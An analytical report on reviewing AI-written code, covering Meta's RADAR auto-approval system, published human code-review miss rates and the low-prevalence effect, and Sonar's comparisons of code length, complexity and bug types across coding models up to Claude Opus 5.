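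Meta's response is RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which can approve code changes without a human reviewer. A central part is the Diff Risk Score, a model that estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta trained such models on past changes that had caused severe faults for users. Meta's language models caught 1.05 to 1.52 times as many of these changes as the logistic regression then in use.

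Most AI-written changes from automated sources go through five stages:

1. RADAR checks the source. A preset prompt for Meta's coding agent, for example, must have a clean record over the past 60 days, with no incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people.
2. Fixed rules send some changes to a person, including those to open-source code and to code covered by financial-reporting law.
3. The Diff Risk Score must be low enough. Prompts with strong safety records qualify if the change is among the safest 50%, and other AI sources if it is among the safest 20%.
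4. A language model reads the change. It must find only safe kinds of edit, such as removing unused code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
5. An approved change waits for a set time before merging, and a person can still reject it.

The default is stricter for changes submitted by people, of which only the safest 5% qualify. People still review some of these after merging. Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds, and one effectively turns off the risk score for automated changes and relies on the language model.

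Adams and colleagues give an example of a threshold that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 50 out of 10,000 changes would cause an incident. The score flags 1,000 changes, including 30 of the 50, so 3% of the flagged changes would cause an incident. The other 9,000 include the remaining 20, or 0.22%. Even before any review, unflagged changes are less than a thirteenth as likely to cause an incident as flagged ones.

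This kind of selection affects Meta's safety figures. RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Developers reverted (undid) the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and the reviewed changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR reviews changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, and the riskier ones stay in the comparison group, so these ratios would be low even if its review were no better than a person's. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random.

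Including unmerged changes in the denominator may also make the system look better than it is, because they can't cause incidents. If all the reverts and incidents came from the 331,720 merged changes, and the rates for other changes also counted only merged ones, the ratios would still be low, at about a half for reverts and one in 31 for incidents. According to Adams and colleagues, experts examined the incidents by hand and attributed none of them to something a human reviewer would have detected, although such judgements are hard to make in hindsight.

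Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, and the approval rate reached 60%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this did not reduce safety, but they give a single pair of ratios for all the changes instead of comparing the periods before and after the threshold was relaxed. A better test would send a random share of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare their outcomes with those of the rest. The test would need to be large, because incidents among these changes are rare.

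Percentile thresholds have another drawback when output is growing. Flagging the riskiest 10% of changes gives people 100 to read out of 1,000, but 300 out of 3,000. If they have time for only 100, the threshold has to fall to 3.3%, and people will no longer review some changes they would have reviewed before. If all changes become riskier and Meta recalculates the percentiles, the safest half will still qualify, even though it is less safe than before.

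### Predictors and AI-written code

Meta already scores AI-written changes with the Diff Risk Score, but Adams and colleagues do not report its accuracy on them separately. *LLMVul* (2026) is a dataset of C and C++ functions that language models wrote for real projects. It is meant to help researchers find out whether vulnerability detectors trained on human code also work on AI code, which the paper still listed as a question to study in September 2026.

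There are reasons to expect defect prediction to be less accurate on AI-written code. A count of past changes is a reasonable measure of a programmer's experience, but a coding agent with 10,000 past changes may remember none of them. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites earlier work that found ten bug patterns in AI-written code that differ from those in human code.

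Size may also be a misleading predictor of defects in AI-assisted code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that AI-assisted changes are smaller and more localized than human ones but need more follow-up changes. A defect-prediction model trained on human code to treat small changes as safe could therefore underestimate the risk of AI-assisted ones, although not every follow-up change fixes a bug. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that AI-written code was nearly seven lines shorter on average than human code, but more of the AI samples contained security vulnerabilities. For defects in general, the result depended on the language, with the AI models producing about 4,000 fewer defective samples than people in Python and 22,000 more in Java.

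Length may still help to predict which of two AI-written programs is more likely to have bugs. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Generation with Complexity Metrics* (2025) found that when GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 failed a programming task, their code tended to be longer and more complex than when they succeeded. Harder tasks may need longer programs, so this doesn't show that the extra length caused the failures.

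Simple features can also predict how much work a coding agent's pull request will create for reviewers. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) analysed 33,707 of these pull requests, using features such as the size of the change and the types of file it touched. Given one high-effort pull request and one other, its model ranked the high-effort one higher 96% of the time. The 20% it ranked highest included 69% of the high-effort ones. That could help a team plan its reviewing time, but effort is different from risk. A two-line change based on a misread requirement may prompt no discussion and still introduce a serious bug.

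## How many defects human reviewers miss

Reviewers missed many defects long before AI wrote code. Published miss rates for human-written code range from about 18%, for a formal inspection process at an insurance company, to 97%, for a planted security flaw that nobody had told the reviewers to look for. The rates vary partly because the defects and the reviewers' working methods differed, and partly because researchers counted differently.

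### Estimating what nobody found

The most direct way to measure a miss rate is to plant defects and count how many the reviewers find. But the researchers choose the defects, and they usually put at least one in every change, whereas only about one change in five introduced a defect in the open-source projects that Kamei and colleagues studied. Volunteers may also look harder than they would at work because they know someone is studying their review.

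Another method is to wait for testers and users to find the remaining defects, as Fagan (1976) did in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. This gives the defect detection percentage described earlier, and it understates the miss rate if some defects are never found. Tracing later bugs to the changes that caused them adds further errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* used the SZZ algorithm to link 1,168 bug fixes to earlier pull requests, then had an AI model check the links, and only 736 passed.

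Researchers can also compare what independent reviewers find to estimate how many defects they missed, a method called capture-recapture. Suppose one reviewer finds six defects and another finds five, including three of the first reviewer's six. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's defects. If the second reviewer also found half of all defects, there are ten in total. Together the reviewers found eight, so they missed two.

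This method assumes that all defects are equally easy to find. If a program has 20 defects and both reviewers find the same eight obvious ones, the method estimates a total of eight and a miss rate of zero, when the true rate is 60%. It is least reliable for errors that no reviewer thinks to look for. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), reviewers often found completely different defects, which left no overlap to calculate from. The researchers instead used the number of defects found per thousand lines, but a high number can mean either a good inspection or bad code.

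### Formal inspections

Fagan developed a formal inspection process at IBM. A typical team had four people: a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester. Each studied the material alone. Then they met, and one of them paraphrased it, covering every piece of logic at least once. They recorded errors without discussing how to fix them. Fagan advised stopping after two hours, because most teams became less effective after that.

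At the insurer Aetna, two programmers used this process for a program of 4,439 statements. Inspections of the design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing found another eight per thousand, and nobody found any more during acceptance testing or six months of use. The inspections therefore missed about 18% of the known errors.

This figure combines two inspections. If all the errors had been present from the start and both inspections were equally effective, each would have missed about 42% of the errors present at the time (0.42 × 0.42 = 0.18). In another case involving systems programming, the two inspections together found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. Fagan warned that such results depend on many factors and don't represent every situation.

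Porter and colleagues ran a randomized experiment at Lucent Technologies with a team building a compiler for telephone-switching software. Over 18 months and 88 inspections, they varied the number of reviewers (one, two or four) and the number of teams (one or two). The typical inspection took 22 person-hours per thousand lines. Larger teams took more effort but did not find significantly more defects per thousand lines. But the researchers stopped using a single reviewer in a single session partway through because it seemed ineffective.

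Larger teams showed no clear benefit, which is surprising because reviewers who find different defects should find more together. Simulations suggested that the experiment could detect a difference of 7.5 percentage points in the share of defects found. But the researchers could only measure defects found per line, which also depends on the quality of the code. Training may help more than extra people. An article in Communications of the ACM reports that when Rifkin and Deimel trained inspectors to understand code instead of teaching them inspection procedure, errors that surfaced after release fell by 90% compared with Fagan's approach.

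### Larger changes and faster reading

Most teams now use a lighter process: a few colleagues each read a change on screen in their own time. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarizes 2,500 such reviews at Cisco, where 50 developers covered 3.2 million lines over ten months ending in 2006. Smart Bear Software, which sold the reviewing tool, analysed the data. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines when a change was longer than 200 lines, and the company puts the rate at almost zero above 400 lines. The article recommends reading no more than 400 lines at once, no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes. The average Cisco review covered 1,280 lines, although a few enormous changes may have raised that average considerably.

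These figures don't show how many defects the reviewers missed. A reviewer who stops after finding two defects has found 20 per thousand lines in a 100-line change but two per thousand in a 1,000-line change. The article's estimate is at least 50 defects per thousand lines of new code. If the longer change contained 50, the reviewer missed 96% of them, but if it contained four, perhaps because most of the edits only renamed a function, the reviewer missed half.

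There is also no single safe reading speed. Fagan suggested inspecting about 150 lines of systems code an hour, but the Aetna team inspected its code at 539 statements an hour and still did well. But no reviewer can speed up indefinitely. The hypothetical team described earlier went from 10 changes of 100 lines each per week to 30 changes of 500 lines each. At 400 lines an hour, its weekly reading time would rise from 2.5 hours to 37.5.

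In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had annotated the change for reviewers beforehand, and the reviewers found hardly any defects. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while explaining the code, or the explanations had stopped reviewers from thinking for themselves. The analysts examined 300 of these reviews and favoured the first interpretation, because reviewers often disputed the notes or raised problems elsewhere in the code. A coding agent can write a fluent explanation without rechecking its work, so its explanations may be less reassuring than a human author's.

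### What reviewers write about

Finding bugs is only part of what reviewers do. At Lucent, 18% of the issues recorded in inspections were true defects, 60% concerned readability or coding conventions, and 22% led to no change. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius) defined defects more broadly and found that 75% of those discovered in review did not affect the software's visible behavior. Fixing them made the code easier to understand and modify. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* sampled 8,639 review discussions from open-source projects and used an AI model to remove those that weren't about confirmed bugs, which left 865, or 10%.

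Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study of Microsoft found that developers also valued review as a way to share knowledge. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) reports that some developers complained that reviews dwelt on minor logic errors at the expense of deeper design problems. None of these percentages is a miss rate, because a reviewer who makes nine comments about style and one about a bug may have found the only bug.

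McIntosh and colleagues studied releases of three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, and counted the bugs that developers fixed in each component during the six months after release. In Qt 5.0.0, reviewers had examined every change to 90% of all components and to 222 of the 254 components with bugs. Bugs appeared in 18% of the fully reviewed components (222 of 1,201) and in 23% of the rest (32 of 138), a difference that was not statistically significant. In Qt 5.1.0 the gap was larger, with bugs in 11% of fully reviewed components and 35% of the rest.

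Discussion predicted bugs after release more consistently than coverage did. Among fully reviewed components, those with more changes approved without discussion had more bugs in all three releases with enough data, even after McIntosh and colleagues controlled for factors such as size and earlier bugs. Approving changes faster than 200 lines an hour predicted more bugs in only one release. The lack of discussion may not have caused the bugs. Several components with little discussion existed only to support an older version of Qt, and the team may have lost interest in them, which could explain both the lack of discussion and the bugs.

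### Planted flaws

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people to review a Java change of about 140 lines for managing employees' vacations. Most had at least three years of professional experience. Every version contained a corner-case bug (one that appears only in unusual situations) and one of two security flaws. In one version, the program pasted an employee number straight into a database query, so an attacker could enter text that changed the query (SQL injection). In the other, the program failed to reject a negative quantity, which a user could exploit. After the first review, the researchers told participants that the change contained a vulnerability and let them look again.

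Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (*Less is More*, 2022) gave 150 people a 160-line code change to review, which handled user registration for a website. The code wrote unencrypted passwords to an error log and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method. Some participants received no special instructions, while others knew from the start that the researchers were interested in security.

| Planted flaw | Instructions | Reviewers who missed it |
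|---|---|---|
| Corner-case bug | None | 70 of 146 (48%) |
| SQL injection | None | 28 of 80 (35%) |
| SQL injection | After a warning | 15 of 80 (19%) |
| Unchecked quantity | None | 52 of 66 (79%) |
| Unchecked quantity | After a warning | 45 of 66 (68%) |
| Password in error log | None | 32 of 33 (97%) |
| Password in error log | Look for security flaws | 22 of 41 (54%) |
| MD5 | None | 26 of 33 (79%) |
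| MD5 | Look for security flaws | 16 of 41 (39%) |

Both flaws in the 2021 experiment, a SQL injection and an unchecked quantity, come from failing to check what a user enters. SQL injection is a textbook example, and many of the reviewers who found it said it was common and easy to notice. If a capable model avoids textbook mistakes, the rate at which reviewers missed the unchecked quantity may be a better guide to how often they will miss the mistakes that remain.

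In the 2022 experiment, telling participants to look for security problems also raised the detection rate across both flaws from 12% to 54%. (Braz and colleagues report an eightfold improvement across all the groups with security instructions, but that is a ratio of odds, not of detection rates.) Many people could recognize the flaws but had been thinking about something else, such as the structure of the code. One of those who missed the MD5 flaw had assumed that there would be a separate security assessment. The only person who noticed the logged password without instructions worked at a bank that sent staff warnings about such logs.

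Checklists brought no significant further improvement, even when they had only seven items, some of which pointed to the planted flaws. Directing reviewers' attention may also have drawbacks. In the 2021 experiment, nobody who had missed the corner-case bug found it when they looked again after the warning, and eight people who missed the unchecked quantity said they had mistaken the corner-case bug for the vulnerability.

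Reviewers at work may do better than these volunteers, because they know the codebase and may have to deal with the consequences of a mistake, or worse, because they have other work to finish. Because every change contained a flaw, the experiments can't show how many false alarms the security instructions would cause on sound code.

### When defects become rare

As models make fewer errors, reviewers will read more correct code between defects. Psychologists have studied a similar situation in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found a similar pattern when people searched for tools among pictures of toys, clothes and other objects. The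 miss rate was 10% when half the images contained a tool, 19% when a tenth did and 31% when 2% did.

People seem to search differently when targets are rare. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that they typically miss a larger share of real targets and raise fewer false alarms, which suggests that they need more evidence before reporting a target. They also give up sooner when they see nothing. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention.

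How often each kind of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A code reviewer who sees small problems every day may likewise miss a type of error that occurs once a year.

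As in the earlier examples, fewer defects may still escape overall. By Fleck and Mitroff's figures, people searching 1,000 images would miss 19 of 100 targets at the 10% rate and about six of 20 at the 2% rate. If code review worked the same way, a model that made a fifth as many defective changes would reduce the number that escaped by two thirds. The team would lose that benefit if it accepted about three times as many changes.

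There is also a limit to how much worse a reviewer can get. The volunteers in the 2021 experiment missed 48% of corner-case bugs. If they missed all of them, about twice as many would escape. Even then, fewer would escape with a new model that made less than 48% as many of these bugs, as long as the amount of code stayed the same. The possible increase is larger for a process that misses fewer errors to begin with. If Aetna's miss rate rose from 18% to 100%, more than five times as many errors would escape.

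Visual search may not be a good guide to code review, however. Fleck and Mitroff's participants knew what they were looking for and usually took less than three seconds per image, whereas a code reviewer may spend an hour trying to work out whether anything is wrong. Some of the misses in the experiment came from pressing the wrong key too quickly, while code reviewers can change their minds before approving. When another group was allowed to correct the previous answer, it missed 4% of targets when they were common and 10% when they were rare. The difference was not statistically significant, but the group had only ten people.

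Radiology is closer to code review, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and have to interpret what they see. The evidence on whether they miss more targets when targets are rare is mixed. Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 study that found no significant effect on accuracy, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which trained radiologists did miss more.

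Where the effect occurs, it is hard to remove. Becker and colleagues report that it persisted when researchers made people wait before answering or showed them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results. In Becker and colleagues' own experiments, students looked for a rare letter T among Ls, and found more of the Ts when the researchers added images that contained a known T and pointed it out afterwards. Airport security systems already insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

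A software company could plant known bugs in pull requests and remove them before merging. But Becker and colleagues found that the benefit of adding targets depended on how often they matched the real ones. Planted `>=` mistakes might keep reviewers alert to that kind of mistake without helping them notice a misread requirement. To plant the right bugs, the company would have to know what kinds of error its reviewers were missing.

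### Trusting a reliable author

Reviewers may also check less because they trust the author. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated systems and do less independent checking. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people accept a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system didn't address. For example, a reviewer might accept an AI's unnecessary copy of an existing function, or not notice that the AI's code doesn't handle a failed payment.

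This differs from the rarity effect. A human and an AI could make equally few errors, but reviewers might check the AI's work less carefully because they expect a machine to be consistent. Reviewers can reasonably check somewhat less as an author becomes more reliable, and spend the time on riskier work. This becomes a problem when trust grows faster than reliability, or when a good record on small repairs leads a reviewer to skim a change to the payment system.

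Spinellis also argues that AI removes a safeguard. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code without AI usually has to understand it first, or the change won't work. When an AI writes a change that passes the automated tests, the reviewer can approve it without understanding it, and may not realize that they don't understand it. People often overestimate how well they can explain things, as psychologists found when they asked students how devices such as sewing machines work. Spinellis expects junior programmers to be at greater risk, because judging code requires much the same skills as writing it.

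Errors in AI-written code may also be harder to notice. A person who misunderstands a function may leave a confused comment or an awkward workaround that alerts the reviewer. Language models tend to write fluently whether or not the code is right, and Spinellis argues that this makes their errors harder to detect. The essay bases this on general psychology and an account of how models predict text, but gives no measurements of how often reviewers miss defects. Reviewers could always approve human-written code without comment, and so without showing that they understood it, but the author had usually worked through the code. Losing that safeguard matters most when the programmer who asked an AI for a change is also the only person who reviews it.

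## Models compared on the same programming tasks

Giving strong and weak models the same programming tasks shows whether better models write longer or more complex code. In the largest series of these comparisons, on more than 4,000 Java tasks, the strongest of the first five models wrote three times as much code as the weakest. Later models don't follow this pattern consistently, and some write less than a third as much code as others with similar test results.

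### The first five models

For *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) gave five models identical prompts for 4,442 Java tasks and ran the answers through SonarQube, which checks code against about 550 rules without running it. SonarQube sorts its warnings into bugs, security vulnerabilities and "code smells", signs of poor design that make code harder to maintain. All three work at Sonar, which sells SonarQube and so benefits if customers decide that AI-written code needs automatic checking. Sonar's choice of rules affects the number of warnings but not the number of lines of code.

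| Model | Tests passed | Lines | Cognitive complexity per 1,000 lines | Total cognitive complexity | Total bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.4% | 120,288 | 116 | 13,965 | 247 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.5% | 196,927 | 106 | 20,811 | 398 |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 209,994 | 126 | 26,450 | 406 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 288,126 | 147 | 42,220 | 352 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.0% | 370,816 | 128 | 47,649 | 423 |

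The models rank in the same order by tests passed as by lines of code written. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 3.1 times as much code as OpenCoder-8B, and its total cognitive complexity was 3.4 times as high. Most of the extra complexity came from length, since complexity per line was only 11% higher. Claude Sonnet 4's code had 44% fewer bugs per line but 71% more bugs in total.

Cyclomatic complexity per thousand lines rose more, from 157 to 220, mostly because Claude Sonnet 4 divided its code into more functions (125 per thousand lines, against 69 for OpenCoder-8B). Each function adds one to the score even if it contains no decisions. The number of decisions per thousand lines rose from 87 to 96, or about 9%.

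Sabra and colleagues also report "issues per passing task", which was 2.11 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.45 for OpenCoder-8B. This figure is hard to interpret because it divides all the warnings, including those in failed solutions, by the number of tasks the model would have passed if its pass rate applied to all 4,442. According to Sonar's *Evaluation Pipeline*, only two of the three sets of tasks come with tests. Those two sets are mostly short exercises and make up about 12% of the tasks. The rest come from real open-source projects, and nobody checked whether the models' solutions to them worked.

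### Similar results from very different amounts of code

The next model Sonar tested, GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, broke the pattern. It passed about 75% of the tests, slightly fewer than Claude Sonnet 4, but wrote 490,010 lines, 32% more. Sarkar reports in *New data on code quality* that GPT-5.2 High passed 80.7% and wrote 974,379 lines. Gemini 3 Pro passed 81.7% with about 289,000 lines, a figure from Vila Lopez's *How to choose your LLM without ruining your Java code*. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro High, wrote 307,000 lines, according to a summary of a Sonar talk by AI Engineer (2026).

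Sarkar concludes that better-performing models tend to write longer and more complex code, and calls Gemini 3 Pro an outlier. Anthropic's later models also depart from this trend. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 639,465 lines and passed 83.6% of the tests, and each of the next two versions wrote less code without a large change in the pass rate. The comparison below covers versions of two model families, with totals calculated from Sonar's figures per thousand lines.

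| Model | Tests passed | Lines | Cognitive complexity per 1,000 lines | Total cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.6% | 566,389 | 132 | 74,800 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.5% | 336,283 | 171 | 57,600 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.9% | 391,456 | 146 | 57,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 702,720 | 151 | 106,300 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.0% | 617,132 | 162 | 99,700 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0% | 750,198 | 143 | 107,500 |

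Opus 4.7 wrote about 40% less code than Opus 4.6 for the same work. Each line was harder to read, with 30% more cognitive complexity, but total complexity fell by 23%. Comments fell from 8.2% of the output to 3.8%. Sarkar notes in *Claude Opus 4.7* that reviewers may need more effort per line, and that the overall effect depends on how a team manages the trade-off between fewer lines and harder ones. Vulnerabilities in Sonar's two most severe classes rose from 109 to 193 per million lines, but their total hardly changed (about 62 against 65) because there was less code.

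OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models are a different kind of exception, because neither code length nor complexity would have predicted their increase in bug warnings. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra*, Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar compared two versions of GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5. Sol passed more tests than GPT-5.5 with 7% more code and almost the same total complexity, but bugs rose from about 354 to 543. Terra passed slightly more tests than GPT-5.5 with less code and less total complexity, but had about 471 bugs.

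The rank correlation between tests passed and lines written is 0.65 across the five original models, GPT-5 at its lowest setting, GPT-5.2 High, Gemini 3 Pro, Opus 4.5, the six models in the second table and Claude Opus 5. A value of 1 would mean that ranking the models by tests passed and by lines written gave the same order. Among the ten models that passed more than 78% of the tests, the correlation is near zero (−0.04), so the early trend doesn't help predict which of today's better models will write more lines.

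Part of the reason may be that the best models' scores are too close to rank reliably. With 544 tested tasks, one percentage point is about five tasks, and Opus 4.7 rose from 82.5% to 83.7% when Sonar refreshed its leaderboard. The line counts seem more stable. Sarkar, in *OpenAI GPT-5.5*, reports 703,324 lines for a test that used ten runs, and a later repeat produced 702,720. The models also used different reasoning settings (minimal for GPT-5, high for GPT-5.2 and medium for GPT-5.5), so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of a newer model.

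A model can be more capable without writing much more code. Opus 4.8's test pass rate was six percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4's, and it wrote 6% more lines of code. It wrote 40% as much code as GPT-5.2 High. It also had 38% fewer bugs than Claude Sonnet 4, although changes to Sonar's rules over the intervening year could account for some of that difference.

### From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

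Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reversed the trend towards shorter code. It passed far more tests than any earlier model but wrote more than twice as much code as Opus 4.8. Sonar (2026) compared the two on 4,441 tasks.

| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 82.9% | 88.6% | up 5.7 points |
| Lines | 391,456 | 916,813 | 2.3 times |
| Functions | 48,734 | 122,650 | 2.5 times |
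| Cognitive complexity per 1,000 lines | 146.4 | 132.3 | down 10% |
| Total cognitive complexity | 57,309 | 121,285 | 2.1 times |
| Bugs per million lines | 672 | 576 | down 14% |
| Total bugs | 263 | 528 | 2.0 times |

The totals follow from the other figures:

0.391456 million lines × 672 = 263 bugs

0.916813 million lines × 576 = 528 bugs

The average answer grew from 88 lines to 206. At 400 lines an hour, the rate recommended after the Cisco study, a reviewer would need 31 minutes to read one instead of 13. If these warnings were the only defects that mattered, a reviewer who caught 60% of them in Opus 4.8's code would have to catch at least 80% in Opus 5's to avoid letting more through.

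Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on the tests. It failed 62 of the 544 tasks that had tests, a third fewer than the 93 that Opus 4.8 failed. This is compatible with the analyser results because tests and analysers find different problems. A test can show that a function returns the wrong number, while an analyser can detect that a program opens a file and never closes it, which might cause no trouble until the program has run for a week. Analysers don't check code against the user's request, so they can't show whether the longer answers to the untested tasks were more often right.

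Sonar warns against using either bug density or the total number of bugs alone, because density fell while the total doubled, and reviewers may have more work even if the code is no worse line by line.

Opus 5's individual functions are easier to read, by Sonar's measures. The average function shrank from 8.0 lines to 7.5, and its cognitive complexity fell from 1.18 to 0.99. Warnings about excessive complexity fell from about 12 to 6 per thousand functions. However, the average answer contains 28 functions, up from 11. Having more functions to trace may slow reviewers down, as the inheritance experiments suggested.

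Both models' code had about 104 decision points per thousand lines. Cyclomatic complexity per thousand lines rose by 4%, but only because there were more functions, and the measure adds one for each function.

### A shift towards less visible bugs

The types of bug changed more than the overall rate. Concurrency bugs, which arise when several parts of a program run at the same time, rose from 105 to 205 per million lines. For example, if a bank account holds $100 and two requests to withdraw $80 arrive together, a program with such a bug can check the balance for both requests before subtracting either amount, so both go through. Each line looks reasonable, and a test that sends one request at a time will pass.

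Concurrency bugs rose from about 41 to 188, accounting for 147 of the 265 additional bugs in Opus 5's code. Bugs involving missing or unsuitable data values account for another 61. Control-flow mistakes, such as a condition that can never be true, rose only from about 17 to 19, even though Opus 5 wrote 2.3 times as much code.

GPT-5.6 Sol changed in a similar way. It had about 264 concurrency bugs, compared with about 116 for GPT-5.5, and this increase accounts for more than three quarters of its additional bugs. Per million lines, GPT-5.2 High had the most concurrency bugs (470) and the fewest control-flow mistakes (22) of the five models in Sarkar's comparison, while Gemini 3 Pro had the fewest concurrency bugs (69) and the most control-flow mistakes (200).

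This fits the theory that better models make fewer obvious errors but still make subtle ones. Sonar says concurrency bugs are easy to miss in code review because they depend on timing and may appear only occasionally. But these comparisons involved no human reviewers, so they can't show how many of the bugs people would miss.

The rate also did not rise steadily across Anthropic's models. It was 133 per million lines for Opus 4.5, 157 for Opus 4.6, 131 for Opus 4.7 and 105 for Opus 4.8, then nearly doubled with Opus 5. A model may also produce more concurrency bugs because it writes more code that does several things at once. Sarkar suggests this explanation for GPT-5.5's results. A simpler program that made every customer wait in turn would avoid these bugs, but it might be too slow to use.

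The security results are mixed too. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the most severe security issues fell by 75% per line, and their total number also fell, from about 30 to 17. Issues one severity level lower rose from about 59 to 179. Cryptography mistakes, such as using a weak algorithm or generating random numbers unsafely, rose from about 17 to 94. Sonar notes that automatic analysis covers these mistakes well. A team that runs such a tool could remove many of them before a person reads the code, so reviewers' work need not increase as much as the number of warnings.

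### When extra code is useful

A longer answer may contain padding or handle more situations. Vila Lopez illustrates the difference between wordy and concise models with two invented Java functions that collect the names of valid users from a list. The wordy version has a loop, several nested checks and a block that catches errors. The concise version collects the names in a few lines, and Vila Lopez presents it as the better code.

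However, if an entry in the list is empty, the long version skips it and continues, while the short version crashes. A serious drawback of the long version is that it silently ignores any error in reading a name, which could hide a fault elsewhere. To choose between the two functions, a reviewer needs to know whether entries can be empty and what the program should do if they are.

Some of Opus 5's additional 525,000 lines may likewise validate input or handle failures that Opus 4.8 ignored, and others may do nothing useful. Opus 5 got more of the short exercises right, but its higher pass rate doesn't show that it needed the extra code to do so. Researchers could find out by removing parts of the longer answers and running a much more thorough set of tests to see which behavior disappears.

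### Why another comparison found short AI code

A much larger study seems to contradict Sonar's results. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 human-written Python, Java and C functions from open-source projects with versions written by three AI models. Each model received the function's signature (its name and inputs) and its docstring (a short description of what it does). The AI versions were about half as long on average.

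| Language | Human lines | AI lines | Human cyclomatic complexity | AI cyclomatic complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12.8 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Java | 14.1 | 7.8 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| C | 26.4 | 11.4 | 6.0 | 3.3 |

Sonar compares AI models with one another, whereas Improta and colleagues compare AI models with people. Stronger models could write more than weaker ones even if both write less than people.

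The models in the larger study were also older or smaller: GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C, and versions of DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder for all three languages. Each could write at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, enough for a typical function, but the limit could cut off the longest ones. The task was also narrower, since a model had to fill in one function and had little reason to add the classes and supporting functions that made up much of the code in Sonar's tests.

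Some of the human code may also have done things the docstring didn't mention. The docstrings averaged between 25 and 39 tokens, roughly a sentence or two, and a function in a working project may have gained many special cases since its author wrote the docstring. Improta and colleagues attribute the difference in length mainly to missing functionality, including input checks and the handling of errors and unusual cases. They had no practical way to test hundreds of thousands of functions, so they can't show how often the shorter versions were adequate.

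Newer or stronger models in the study wrote longer functions in some comparisons but not all. On samples of 1,000 Python and 1,000 Java tasks, gpt-oss-20B wrote longer functions than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qwen2.5-Coder scores higher than DeepSeek-Coder on a common programming benchmark, and its functions were longer in Python and C but shorter in Java.

A test of a newer model helps reconcile the two sets of results. Improta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 600 tasks from CQBench, a benchmark they built from the same collection. On average, its functions were 99% as long as the human versions in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. Opus 4.8 is one of the less wordy recent models in Sonar's tests. The finding that AI writes half as much code as people is therefore probably out of date for the strongest models, at least on tasks like these.

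The Sonar and CQBench figures can't be combined to show that Opus 5 writes 2.3 times as much code as a person. Its extra code on Sonar's tasks included 74,000 additional functions, while a CQBench task asks for only one function. No human programmers completed Sonar's tasks for comparison.

### Complexity after controlling for length

In the larger study, Improta and colleagues also tested whether more complex functions produce more warnings. In human-written Java, the rank correlation between cyclomatic complexity and the number of warnings was about 0.49, but it fell to 0.13 after they controlled for length. The correlation for nesting depth fell from about 0.49 to 0.15. For security warnings, none of the measures had a correlation stronger than 0.21 in any language after they controlled for length. El Emam and colleagues found the same confounding by size in human code.

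Even the small remaining correlation may be partly circular. The Java analyser counts excessive complexity as a defect, and complexity warnings make up 28,500 of the 202,129 warnings (14%) in the human-written code. A function with many branches is therefore likely to get at least one extra warning even if the branches contain no mistake.

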